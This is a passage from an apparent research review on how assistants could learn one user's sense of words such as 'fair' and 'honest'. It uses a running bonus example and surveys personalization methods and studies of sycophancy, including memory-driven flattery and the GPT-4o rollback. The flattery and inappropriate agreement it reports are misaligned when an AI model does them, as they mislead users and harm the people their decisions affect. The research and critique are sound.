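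To personalize the shared model, the researchers needed questions that would show how people differ. They had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on every value, then used principal components analysis, which is also used to map repertory grids, to find the main patterns in their disagreements. For each of the top 25 patterns, they kept the post and value that showed it most clearly. All 1,079 participants answered these 25 questions. For each value, the researchers then trained a program that uses the shared model's predictions and a person's 25 answers to predict how that person would rate a new post.

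Personalization raised the correlation by 0.040, or about 14 per cent. Epstein and colleagues emphasize a 66 per cent improvement on the agreement between two people, but the shared model accounts for about 70 per cent of that improvement. Some of the 0.040 may come from extra training data rather than from knowing the person. The personalized programs learned from ratings of 3,000 posts and the shared model from 600, and the researchers' comparison has no version with the extra posts but without the 25 answers. Personalization changed the predictions for humility more than those for any other value, although none of the 25 questions asked about humility. People's answers about other values may reveal how they understand humility, but the extra training data could also explain the change.

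The test used new posts but the same people as the training data, which included roughly 17 of each person's 30 posts. Predictions might be worse for someone who had answered only the 25 questions.

It is also unclear how much of the disagreement is about what the words mean. Someone who sees no humility in the post about disabilities may have a narrower concept of humility, or may have read the post as a complaint. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Ana might likewise notice unfairness more readily than her staff and still mean the same thing by the word.

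### Past judgements or demographic details?

Research on predicting people's judgements gives little support for guessing what Ana means from her age, sex or occupation when an assistant has no examples from her. According to *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2023 that adding people's demographic details to a model did not significantly improve its predictions of how they would label texts. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) grouped people by the values that seemed to explain their past judgements, and these groups predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups.

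Dobrinoiu and colleagues instead tried using a person's other annotations to predict which values that person would see in a text. Five computer science students read 50 comments by Dutch residents on energy policy. They labelled each comment's sentiment, emotions, argument and topic, then chose the values it expressed from a standard list. Their agreement on values was barely above chance (0.014 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, predict which values each student had chosen.

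The researchers scored the predictions from 0 to 1, with deductions for values the model missed and values it wrongly added. With no information about the student, the model averaged 0.217. With all four kinds of label for the comment and for nine similar comments, it averaged about 0.35. The highest score for a single student was 0.444, for the one who knew most about theories of values. Giving the model only one kind of label, such as emotions, did not reliably help.

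This result is encouraging, but the study is tiny and doesn't directly compare past judgements with demographic details, because the baseline used neither. The model also had the student's other labels for the comment it was judging. For Ana, this would be like predicting whether she will call a new division fair after she has already said how she feels about it. None of the 21 set-ups used a different student's labels, so some of the gain may come from seeing any student's labels.

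### Where could an assistant keep Ana's meaning?

An assistant could store what it learns from Ana's examples by writing a definition, keeping the examples themselves, training a reward model for her alone, or teaching the language model a new word. These options differ in how easily Ana could find and fix a mistake.

| Form | What Ana could inspect | How she could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition | All of it | Edit the text |
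| Stored examples | The cases, but not what the model infers from them | Delete, relabel or add cases |
| Reward model with named features | The features and their weights | Change a weight or switch off a feature |
| Ordinary reward model | Only the scores it gives | Supply more choices and retrain it |
| New word embedding | The model's own description of the word, which may be wrong | Supply more examples and retrain it |

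A definition is the easiest to check, but it may leave things out. Durstewitz and Buehler found that people's own definitions of everyday nouns barely improved predictions of their choices. Sorensen was more successful with descriptions that a language model wrote from a person's past judgements. These "value profiles" kept more than 70 per cent of the examples' predictive information. An assistant could write such a profile of Ana's sense of "fair" and show it to her. She might accept a plausible profile that was wrong, so the assistant should also show her how the profile would apply to a new case.

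The missing 30 per cent is a reason to keep the examples as well. If Ana once refused to count sales from an inherited client, a short profile might omit this, but the assistant could still find the original case. Language models differ in how well they use such examples. Sorensen found that training models to follow instructions makes them worse at adopting an individual's subjective judgements, and developed a further training method that reduces this problem.

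### A reward model for one person

In ordinary training, developers fit one reward model to everybody's choices. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, instead built one for each user from fewer than 100 choices. They gave GPT-4o a questionnaire with several possible answers to each question, and asked it to name 20 features on which the answers differed, such as how humorous they were. A smaller model scored every answer on each feature from 1 to 5. The only thing left to learn about a user was how much weight to give each feature:

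reward = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

Suppose Ana's weights are 1 for "rewards results" and 0.5 for "rewards effort". Dividing by sales scores 5 for results and 3 for effort, so its reward is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. Dividing by hours scores 3 and 5, so its reward is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. Using the Bradley–Terry formula, the model would predict a 73 per cent chance that Ana chooses sales over hours. If she saw the weights and said that effort mattered as much as results, the assistant could raise the second weight to 1, and both divisions would have a reward of 8.

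Thonet and colleagues tested the method on eight invented users who liked different styles of explanation. After learning from 50 choices, it picked the user's preferred answer out of four 75.3 per cent of the time, against 72.0 per cent for an ordinary reward model. On a role-playing task with ten characters and three possible actions, the figures were 69.4 and 63.9 per cent. Small language models given all the user's earlier choices in their prompt did much worse. The best scored 37.5 per cent on the explanations, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

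Thonet and colleagues point out that users could see which features affect their assistant and opt out of some. This is an advantage over an ordinary reward model, but the list of features limits what the model can learn. If it has no feature for parental leave, no set of weights can represent what Ana thinks about it. The invented users also suit the method unusually well, because the researchers defined all eight by three traits (expertise, level of detail and tone) and GPT-4o made all their choices. Real people are surely less consistent, and their reasons may not be on any list of features.

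### Teaching a model a new word

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding. For one word, they followed each training question with a request that used the new word to describe the kind of answer wanted, and paired it with a one-sentence answer. Training adjusted the embedding until the request made one-sentence answers more likely than the model's usual long ones. In principle, an assistant could learn "Ana-fair" this way and keep "fair" for the common meaning.

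The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on new words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the new word moved the model's behaviour 92 per cent of the way from its usual answers to those in the training data. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead was much less effective with Gemma, but worked quite well with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. So if a large assistant can learn from examples in its prompt, training it on a personal word may offer little advantage.

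Ana couldn't read the embedding, but she could ask the model what the word meant. Hewitt and colleagues tested such descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the word. Detailed descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, moved behaviour 83 per cent of the way on average. But some descriptions worked for reasons a person would not guess. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it shortened Gemini's replies too. If the model described "Ana-fair" in such words, which the researchers call "machine-only synonyms", Ana could not tell from the description whether it had learned her meaning. She would have to judge by the divisions it proposed.

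The method also needs far more examples than Ana is likely to provide. Each simple concept took 2,100 examples, written by a language model. A model could turn Ana's few judgements into thousands of examples, but it would fill the gaps with its own idea of fairness, which she wanted to avoid. Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether a new word could capture one person's sense of an existing word.

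### Two datasets with no detectable personal signal

The most serious evidence against per-user reward models comes from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each user's reward into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to the user alone:

reward for user u = e · V(w + d_u)

Here e is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a reply to a given request, and V is a small set of directions in the space of those numbers, each a possible way for one reply to be better than another. The weights w are the same for all users, and d_u is how far user u departs from them. Setting every d_u to zero gives every user the same reward model. If the d_u terms capture real differences between users, removing them should make predictions worse.

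The researchers applied this to people's choices between chatbot replies in two public datasets. They used 1,029 people from PRISM, which covers conversations on value-laden subjects, and 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 choices each. On Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67 per cent of the choices not used to fit it. Removing the personal part changed this by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the variation between runs. In both datasets, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

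More data per person did not help, even for the 37 people who had made 250 or more choices. The method also could not adapt to new users. When the researchers fitted a personal part for 60 new people from five choices each, accuracy was about 1.2 points lower than with the shared part alone, although the difference was within the variation between runs. With 50 choices each, there was still no gain.

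To check whether their method had found nothing because it was poor, the researchers also tested it on data that they knew contained differences between users. They invented 60 users with conflicting tastes. On one set of held-out choices, a user's own direction predicted the choice correctly 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a single shared direction. They also added artificial preferences to the real PRISM data, opposite for two groups of users, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. These preferences were strong and simple, and Eldagla and colleagues accept that the original data could still contain weaker ones or ones that take a different form.

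They also found an error in the public code for LoRe, a 2025 method for building per-user reward models. The code formatted the reply a person had chosen as ordinary text and the rejected reply as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a program could identify the chosen reply by its punctuation. Correcting this cut accuracy from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent.

### Why do the results differ?

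Some of the positive results, including Thonet and colleagues', come from invented users, and Eldagla and colleagues' method also works on invented users. Thonet and colleagues' results show that a reward model can learn clear, consistent tastes from a few dozen choices, but they don't show that real people have such tastes. With real people, Epstein and colleagues found only a small gain from personalization, and part of it may come from extra training data.

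The studies also collected different kinds of evidence. Epstein and colleagues asked everyone the same 25 questions, which they had chosen because people answered them differently. A choice between two chatbot replies may depend on accuracy, length, tone and other qualities that most people judge alike, so hundreds of such choices could reveal less about a person than answers to those 25 questions.

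A personal sense of a word would be especially hard to find in those datasets. Eldagla and colleagues looked for general tendencies that affect a person's choices across all kinds of request. Ana's sense of "fair" matters when she asks about bonuses or holiday rotas, but not when she asks for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. Even if she always used the word in the same sense, it might affect only a handful of 225 choices. The paper therefore gives good reason to doubt that an assistant could learn what Ana means from her general reactions to its replies, but it gives little evidence about what the assistant could learn by asking her which of two divisions is fairer.

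### Choosing the next question

Asking about randomly chosen cases wastes some of the user's time, because the assistant could have predicted many of the answers. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, built a system called UserAlign that chooses its questions more carefully. A language model writes a pool of possible answers to the user's request, and the system treats the user's taste as an unknown direction among them. It then works as follows:

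1. It finds the answer that best fits the user's choices so far.
2. It finds the answer that could beat this one by the most, given every taste that is still possible.
3. It asks the user to choose between the two, and rules out all tastes that conflict with the choice.
4. It stops when no remaining answer could be much better than the current favourite.

The researchers tested UserAlign with people recruited online, who asked for either food recommendations or images. The table shows how often participants who followed their own tastes preferred the final result to the model's default answer. In the comparison method, the system asked about random pairs.

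| Task | Questions | UserAlign | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food (20 candidates) | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food (20 candidates) | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images (40 candidates) | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images (40 candidates) | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

On food, five questions gave a win rate of nearly 80 per cent, and ten gave about 86 per cent. Choosing the questions carefully made a noticeable difference for food but hardly any for images, where the differences were smaller than the margin of error.

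These win rates are much more impressive than the gains in the other studies, but they may only partly reflect personal taste. Some recommendations in the pool were probably better than the default for nearly everyone, and a few comparisons would help the system find them. A fair check would be to give each person an answer selected using someone else's choices. If that answer also won 80 per cent of the time, the system would mostly have found a popular answer.

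UserAlign is fast because it assumes that people never make a mistake. Pădurean and colleagues defend this assumption for short sessions in which users know what they want. But participants in Marti and colleagues' study gave the same answer when asked again only 88 per cent of the time. If each of Ana's ten choices had an independent 88 per cent chance of reflecting her settled view, there would be only a 28 per cent chance that all of them did, and a single slip could rule out the division she would have liked best. An assistant could guard against this by repeating any question whose answer had eliminated a strong candidate.

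The system also starts over with each request, so Ana's ten answers would improve this year's proposal but not next year's. To also learn what she means by "fair", an assistant would have to store her answers and ask which division was fairer, rather than which one she would choose.

### When is a question worth asking?

Even a well-chosen question takes time to answer. Pădurean and colleagues' sessions lasted about 7.5 minutes and included 13 or 23 comparisons, depending on the task, which is roughly 25 seconds per comparison, including time spent on the instructions. Ana might need a minute to answer a question in her own words.

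A simple rule from decision theory compares this cost with the loss that the question could prevent. Let p be the chance that the assistant's default sense is wrong for this request, q the chance that the question would reveal this, L the loss if the error goes uncorrected, and c the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the error survives only if the question fails to reveal it, so the expected loss is p × (1 − q) × L, plus the cost c. Asking is therefore better when:

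p × q × L > c

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the default sense of "fair" is wrong, that asking Ana would reveal this 80 per cent of the time when it is, and that answering takes her one minute. If a wrong proposal would waste 20 minutes of her time, asking would save her an expected 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If she could fix the proposal in two minutes, asking would save only 0.48 minutes, less than the minute she needs to answer, so the assistant should just write a draft. Asking breaks even when a wrong proposal would waste a little over four minutes.

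The assistant doesn't need a precise estimate of p to use this rule. Asking is worthwhile if p is above about 6 per cent when the possible loss is 20 minutes, or above about 63 per cent when it is two minutes. For a new user, the assistant could start with how often people use the word in other senses, then replace this with what it learns about the user. But p should count only differences that affect the task. In a year when every sense of "fair" leads to the same bonuses, the assistant has no reason to ask which one Ana means.

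The wording of the question affects both q and c. Asking Ana to define "fair" might take a minute and reveal the error only 40 per cent of the time, since people's definitions leave so much out. With a possible loss of 20 minutes, this would save an average of 2.4 minutes for the one minute it takes. Showing her two divisions in euros might take half a minute and reveal the error 80 per cent of the time, which would save an average of 4.8 minutes.

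Stating the interpretation in the draft takes even less of Ana's time. She might need six seconds, or 0.1 minutes, to read "in equal shares" beside the figures. That is worthwhile even when the possible loss is only two minutes, because the expected saving of 0.48 minutes is greater than the reading time.

The simple rule leaves out the harm a question can do. Suppose a leading question leads Ana to reject the default in 10 per cent of the cases where it is right. With p at 0.3 and a possible loss of 20 minutes, this adds an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4 minutes. The assistant should still ask, but the benefit falls from 4.8 minutes to 3.4, before subtracting the time taken by asking.

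L is the hardest quantity to estimate. It is small when Ana will read a draft and can easily correct it, and much larger when she won't see the mistake, as when an assistant screens job applicants for her. It also includes losses to other people, such as employees misled by an ambiguous bonus policy.

A small error can also justify a question if it would recur. Suppose Ana uses the word in a monthly report, and she loses two minutes each time the assistant uses the wrong sense, without noticing why. One question could save 12 × 0.48 = 5.76 minutes over the year, provided that the assistant remembers the answer and her meaning stays the same. By the next bonus, the assistant might put the chance that its stored sense is wrong at only 10 per cent. With 20 minutes at stake, the expected saving would be 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes, so it should still take one minute of her time to check.

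## When does adopting a user's meaning become sycophancy?

An assistant that has learned what Ana means by "fair" can draft the bonuses she wants, but it can also predict which answer she hopes for when she asks whether her plan is fair. *Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Agreement alone isn't sycophantic, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, where an assistant supports a claim, preference or self-assessment although the context "calls for correction, qualification, or resistance".

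### Three replies to "Is my plan fair?"

Suppose Ana plans to pay €6,000, €3,600 and €2,400, in line with raw sales, and asks, "Is my plan fair?" The assistant could reply, "Yes, it rewards the people who earned it." That would please her, but it treats her standard as the only one and leaves her unprepared for complaints. The assistant could also reply, "No, a fair plan would pay everyone €4,000." That ignores her question and replaces her contested sense of "fair" with another contested sense.

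A better reply would be: "These bonuses aren't quite fair by your own standard, because you've told me that clients an employee took over from a predecessor shouldn't count. Without that client, the bonuses would be €4,500, €4,500 and €3,000. Your lowest-paid employee may still object that this ignores need, and anyone who thinks fairness means equal treatment would expect €4,000 each." Ana will probably like this less than the flattering reply, although it follows her meaning of fairness more closely. An assistant that applies her concept carefully will sometimes have to tell her that she has broken her own rule.

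To give this reply, the assistant has to interpret "fair" as Ana uses it and report whether the plan is fair in that sense. It doesn't have to endorse the result, which would mean saying as its own view that the plan is fair. Similarly, a historian can report that a duel was honourable by the standards of 1800 without approving of duels. If Ana only wants a draft, the assistant just has to interpret what she means. To endorse her view, it would need some reason beyond the fact that she holds it.

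*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), which tests assistants that keep notes on their users, uses a related distinction for grading. A language model judges the answers, with instructions that empathy and politeness are not endorsement and that a claim must enter the answer's conclusion to count as endorsed. By this rule, the assistant can say it understands why Ana wants to reward her best salesperson. The rule is less clear about "fair by your standard", which includes her claim in the conclusion but adds a qualification that changes what the assistant is asserting.

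### Redefining a word to win approval

Suppose Ana next asks whether an advertisement is honest. It promises savings of "up to 40 per cent", which one customer achieved, while a typical customer saved 3 per cent. The assistant says the advertisement would mislead people. Ana answers that she uses "honest" to mean that every statement is true. The advertisement is honest by that definition, and an assistant that always adopted its user's meanings would have to say so.

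Ana wants to call the advertisement honest because customers take the word to mean that nobody is misleading them. Her definition would let her use the word even if the advertisement does mislead them. She might be doing this knowingly. She might also be sincere, having thought the advertisement was fine and then looked for a definition that made her right when somebody objected. In the experiment with the trick questionnaire, many people argued for the opposite of moral views they had expressed minutes earlier, so her sincerity is weak evidence that she held the definition all along.

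An assistant can also give a user the excuse for loosening a definition. If Ana asks for help answering a complaint about an advertisement, the assistant might suggest that the advertisement is "technically honest", and she might adopt the phrase. If the assistant then stores her new definition, it will also accept later advertisements that are only technically honest.

### Is it a concept or a rationalisation?

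If Ana really uses "honest" to mean "literally true", her definition should also fit cases where she has nothing to gain. The assistant could check how she used the word before this advertisement. She may have called a supplier's brochure dishonest last month because hardly anyone could get the advertised discount. The assistant could also have asked her to judge five literally true but misleading advertisements from other firms before she knew her own was in question.

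Suppose she means literal truth but 12 per cent of her answers are slips, roughly the rate at which participants in Marti and colleagues' study contradicted themselves. The chance that she would call three or more of the five dishonest is then about 1.4 per cent. If she did, slips would be an unlikely explanation, and the assistant would have good reason to doubt the definition.

The definition could still be an incomplete account of a real concept. Ana might point out that her advertisement gives the typical saving in small print and the others don't. The assistant can then ask about another firm's advertisement with similar small print. If she needs a new exception each time, and every exception favours her, she is probably fitting the definition to the verdict she wants. Cases that reverse who benefits are especially useful. For a rule about parental leave, the assistant could ask what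 Ana would expect if she were the employee.

This is a workable test of whether someone has a concept, if the assistant collects the judgements early enough. It can't show that the concept is a good one. An owner might call every literally true advertisement honest, even one that had fooled her. The assistant should understand that this is what she means by "honest", but it shouldn't tell customers that her advertisement is honest.

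### When an assistant remembers an excuse

Nobody seems to have tried this consistency test on people who use assistants. The closest experiment is in *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), which studied what happens when an assistant remembers a user's self-serving principle. For each of 200 moral dilemmas with broad agreement about the right action, a language model invented a principle that would make the wrong action seem acceptable. A simulated user expressed this principle in a short chat. A model then chose between the two actions, given either the whole chat or notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. Another version of the experiment used misconceptions about science and medicine.

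The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer, given without any history, to the wrong answer that the user's belief favoured.

| What the model saw | Moral dilemmas | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The principle had much more influence as a note than as part of the original chat. Bensal and colleagues think this is because the notes keep the user's belief but leave out the context that corrected it. In another comparison, Mem0's rate on moral dilemmas was 43.7 per cent when the assistant had supported the user in the chat and 42.1 per cent when it had criticised them, so the criticism barely lowered it. When the user had accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9 per cent.

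Notes also helped when the user had been right, correcting between 72 and 87 per cent of the model's initial wrong answers to moral questions. The models may therefore have been treating the notes as evidence about the right answer, with no particular tendency to flatter, though Ana would get the same bad advice in either case.

The moral questions allowed only two answers, so a model could not indicate that an action was acceptable by the user's principle but wrong by most people's. Some answers counted as sycophantic may therefore have been based only on the user's principle. But a model that answers this way without making it clear still misleads the user.

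### Do profiles make assistants more agreeable?

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used conversations between a chatbot and 38 US students, who each sent it about 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

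Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 36 per cent of the time and GPT 4.1 Mini 73 per cent. Adding a profile distilled from a student's chats raised these rates by 45, 33 and 16 percentage points. The full chats raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The conflicts weren't the students' own, so the profiles are unlikely to have contained facts that excused the behaviour. However, the prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain part of the increase.

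Of the other two models, GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the profiles or the chats. Llama 4 Scout became 25 points more agreeable when given the students' chats, but not when given their profiles. It also became 15 points more agreeable after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user.

In a second test, students rated how closely explanations of US policy matched their own politics. Giving a model access to a student's chats did not improve the match on average. But students rated the match about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale when the model had correctly inferred their politics than when it could not. So the better an assistant understands Ana's view of fairness, the more it may slant its explanations towards that view.

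Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each written for a particular character and designed to draw unwarranted agreement, and gave them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that character just before the message raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different character made little difference, and a long technical conversation lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so extra text alone can't explain the result.

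How the user wrote mattered more than the profile. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages when the writer seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent when the writer seemed open to it. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a model that agreed with 93 per cent of opinions on certain topics when the prompt set up a casual chat with a friend. The same model agreed with 5 per cent under a neutral prompt and 2 per cent when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. Ana may get a more independent answer if she asks for objections or describes the plan without saying whose it is.

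### Why personalization sometimes has the opposite effect

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that a user profile can make an assistant more willing to challenge the user. They gave nine models the same questions with and without a randomly chosen description of the user, including details such as age, employment and personality. A language model then compared each pair of answers, so a result of 50 per cent would mean the description made no difference.

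On 250 personal-advice questions, the personalized answer was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8 per cent of pairs. On 250 conflicts in which the user was at fault, personalization did not change how the models assigned blame (50.3 per cent). The personalized answers were more emotionally supportive in about 65 per cent of pairs on both sets. In debates, however, the personalized answer was more open to the user's opinion 70.4 per cent of the time.

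Kelley and Riedl suggest that models behave like advisers when somebody asks for advice and like peers in a debate. The profile's contents may matter too. Kelley and Riedl's profiles gave personal traits but no opinions on the question. ASCII description of a user as anxious gives a model some reason to doubt that a problem is as bad as the user thinks, whereas a record that the user considers something acceptable gives it an answer to copy. This would help explain why Bensal and colleagues found such large effects from stored principles, though it doesn't explain the results from debates. Ana's profile would contain her opinions about fairness, so the more worrying results are probably closer to her case.

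All these experiments relied on language models to grade at least some of the answers, and most used invented users. The size of the effect depends so much on the model and the form of the profile that Ana could not use any single figure to predict it for her own assistant.

### Testing for over-personalization

An assistant can also bring a user's views into answers where they don't belong. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-personalization and divides it into irrelevant personal references, repetition and sycophancy. Its 1,700 test items include moral and social dilemmas that test whether the assistant sides with the user. Adding a memory system lowered the models' overall scores by 26 to 61 per cent, and the more elaborate systems tended to do worse. Just over half of the items test repetition, so the overall score is a poor measure of sycophancy. On the dilemmas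 alone, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the user's side fell from 83 out of 100 to between 43 and 51.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much more alarming median failure rate of 97.8 per cent across 18 models on their sycophancy items. But they had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted an item as a failure if even one of three answers was sycophantic. If a model's three answers were independent, a failure rate of 72 per cent per answer would produce 97.8 per cent per item. The result shows that these models handled difficult cases badly, but not how often such cases come up.

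These benchmarks need items where it is clear whether a memory should count. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that liking a city does not make it a country's capital. Ana's question is harder to score because the assistant should use her meaning to say whether the plan meets her standard, but not to decide whether her staff have a reasonable complaint.

### Where the agreeableness comes from

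The best-known case of sycophancy began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This failure did not depend on the assistant knowing its user's concepts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the company's explanation that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to add personalization features that would let users control how ChatGPT behaved. The later experiments suggest that personalization can also make sycophancy worse.

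In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic catalogued the values in 308,210 conversations with Claude and measured how it responded to users' values. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 per cent of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6 per cent and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent. It also tended to repeat values that users had raised, such as authenticity. The researchers could not tell how much of this mirroring was appropriate and how much was sycophancy. To distinguish the two, they would have to know whether the user in each conversation needed help acting on a value or a second opinion about it.

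Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support in three public datasets for the common explanation that sycophancy arises because human raters prefer agreement and training passes this preference on. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference came from cases where the user was right. But when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points among people voting on an open chatbot site and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Whether training rewards misplaced agreement may therefore depend on which raters a developer uses and what it asks them.

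Developers also use language models to grade answers during training, and those models may have to interpret contested words. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded answers that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. But a supportive friend might well tell Ana that her advertisement is misleading.

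To see whether such criteria affect behaviour, the researchers trained a small Llama model on 20 values they selected as likely to encourage sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time on average when the criteria favoured the value, and 36.9 per cent when they favoured its opposite. With 20 randomly chosen values, favouring the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

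### What agreeable assistants do to people

The flattery may also harm Ana's employees. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. On seven-point scales, those with the sycophantic assistant were about one point more convinced that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted their assistant more and rated its answers more highly. The sycophantic assistant mentioned the other person less often, which may help explain the result. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, and again find that sycophancy made people less willing to take responsibility and make amends.

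The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the other assistant's resistance. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. In one study, 1,099 people discussed a conflict, and the sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral one did. This partly conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' account, though the two teams also measured different things.

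In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who did so with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They did not spend less time with other people. When another 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them than to praise its objectivity.

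If Ana's assistant used her sense of "fair" to make her feel understood and never mentioned her employees' views, she might be less willing to adjust the bonuses when an employee complained.

### Giving both meanings

The assistant could state which meaning it is using and also give the common one. For the advertisement, it might say, "Every statement is true, so it is honest in your sense. Most customers would expect an honest advertisement not to mislead them, but this one would mislead them." Ana then gains very little by redefining the word, because she still hears the criticism. The assistant also doesn't have to decide whether her definition is a sincere concept or an excuse.

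"Fair" may not have a single common meaning to put beside hers, so it would be more useful for the assistant to say which employees might object and why. It should also make the disagreement hard to miss, and giving the amounts in euros would help. Kelley and Riedl warn that people may take warm, cautious wording as agreement even when a careful reading shows otherwise, so she might read "fair by your standard" as just "fair".

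No experiment has tested this two-part answer, but broader remedies have clear drawbacks. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only where appropriate. With the full conversation history, its accuracy rose by 31.6 points on questions where a memory conflicted with evidence. On questions that needed personalization, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory system. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse on average. Pulipaka and colleagues filtered out memories that weren't similar enough to the question. The strictest filter cut sycophancy failures from 88 to 14 per cent but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20 to 97 per cent. If a filter removed what Ana means by "fair", her assistant would go back to using the default meaning.

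Changing how an assistant stores Ana's meaning looks more promising. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy, without losing factual recall, by including the assistant's side of the conversation when extracting memories and by summarising the history. Ana's assistant might store, "For bonuses, Ana uses 'fair' to mean proportional to the sales an employee won. I pointed out that this ignores need." That is safer than storing "Sales-based bonuses are fair", which leaves out the objection and the fact that this is Ana's view.

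Developers would need a better measure of success than Ana's rating of the answer, since people tend to rate flattering answers highly. They could instead ask users to predict who would object to a plan and why, then compare the predictions with what those people say. After reading the two-part answer, Ana should at least be able to predict her lowest-paid employee's complaint.

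## Can knowledge of a person's concepts be used to manipulate them?

Ana's ladder starts at "rewards results" and ends at "I look after people who depend on me". It shows which words she responds to and which values lie behind them. Its opposite ends also show her fear that the firm will close and she will let her staff down. Anyone who wanted to sell her something could use all of this.

Suppose a software company that knows Ana's ladder offers her a program for dividing bonuses, at €1,200 a year. The company could write: "This program rewards results. It divides bonuses by sales and lets you leave out clients that an employee took over from a predecessor." Or it could write: "This program rewards results. Firms that ignore results don't last, and your people depend on you." If the program counts all sales, including those from inherited clients, it doesn't reward results in Ana's sense,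 and the second message persuades her only if she assumes that it does.

*Manipulation* means influencing someone by bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it. Both messages fit Ana's ladder, so the fit alone doesn't make the second manipulative. The first helps her check whether the program meets her standard, while the second uses a familiar phrase and a fear to discourage her from checking. One rough test is whether a message would still work if she knew why the company had worded it that way. She would probably be glad that the company knew her rule about inherited clients, but angry to learn that it had mentioned her staff because her ladder ended there.

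### Ladders in advertising

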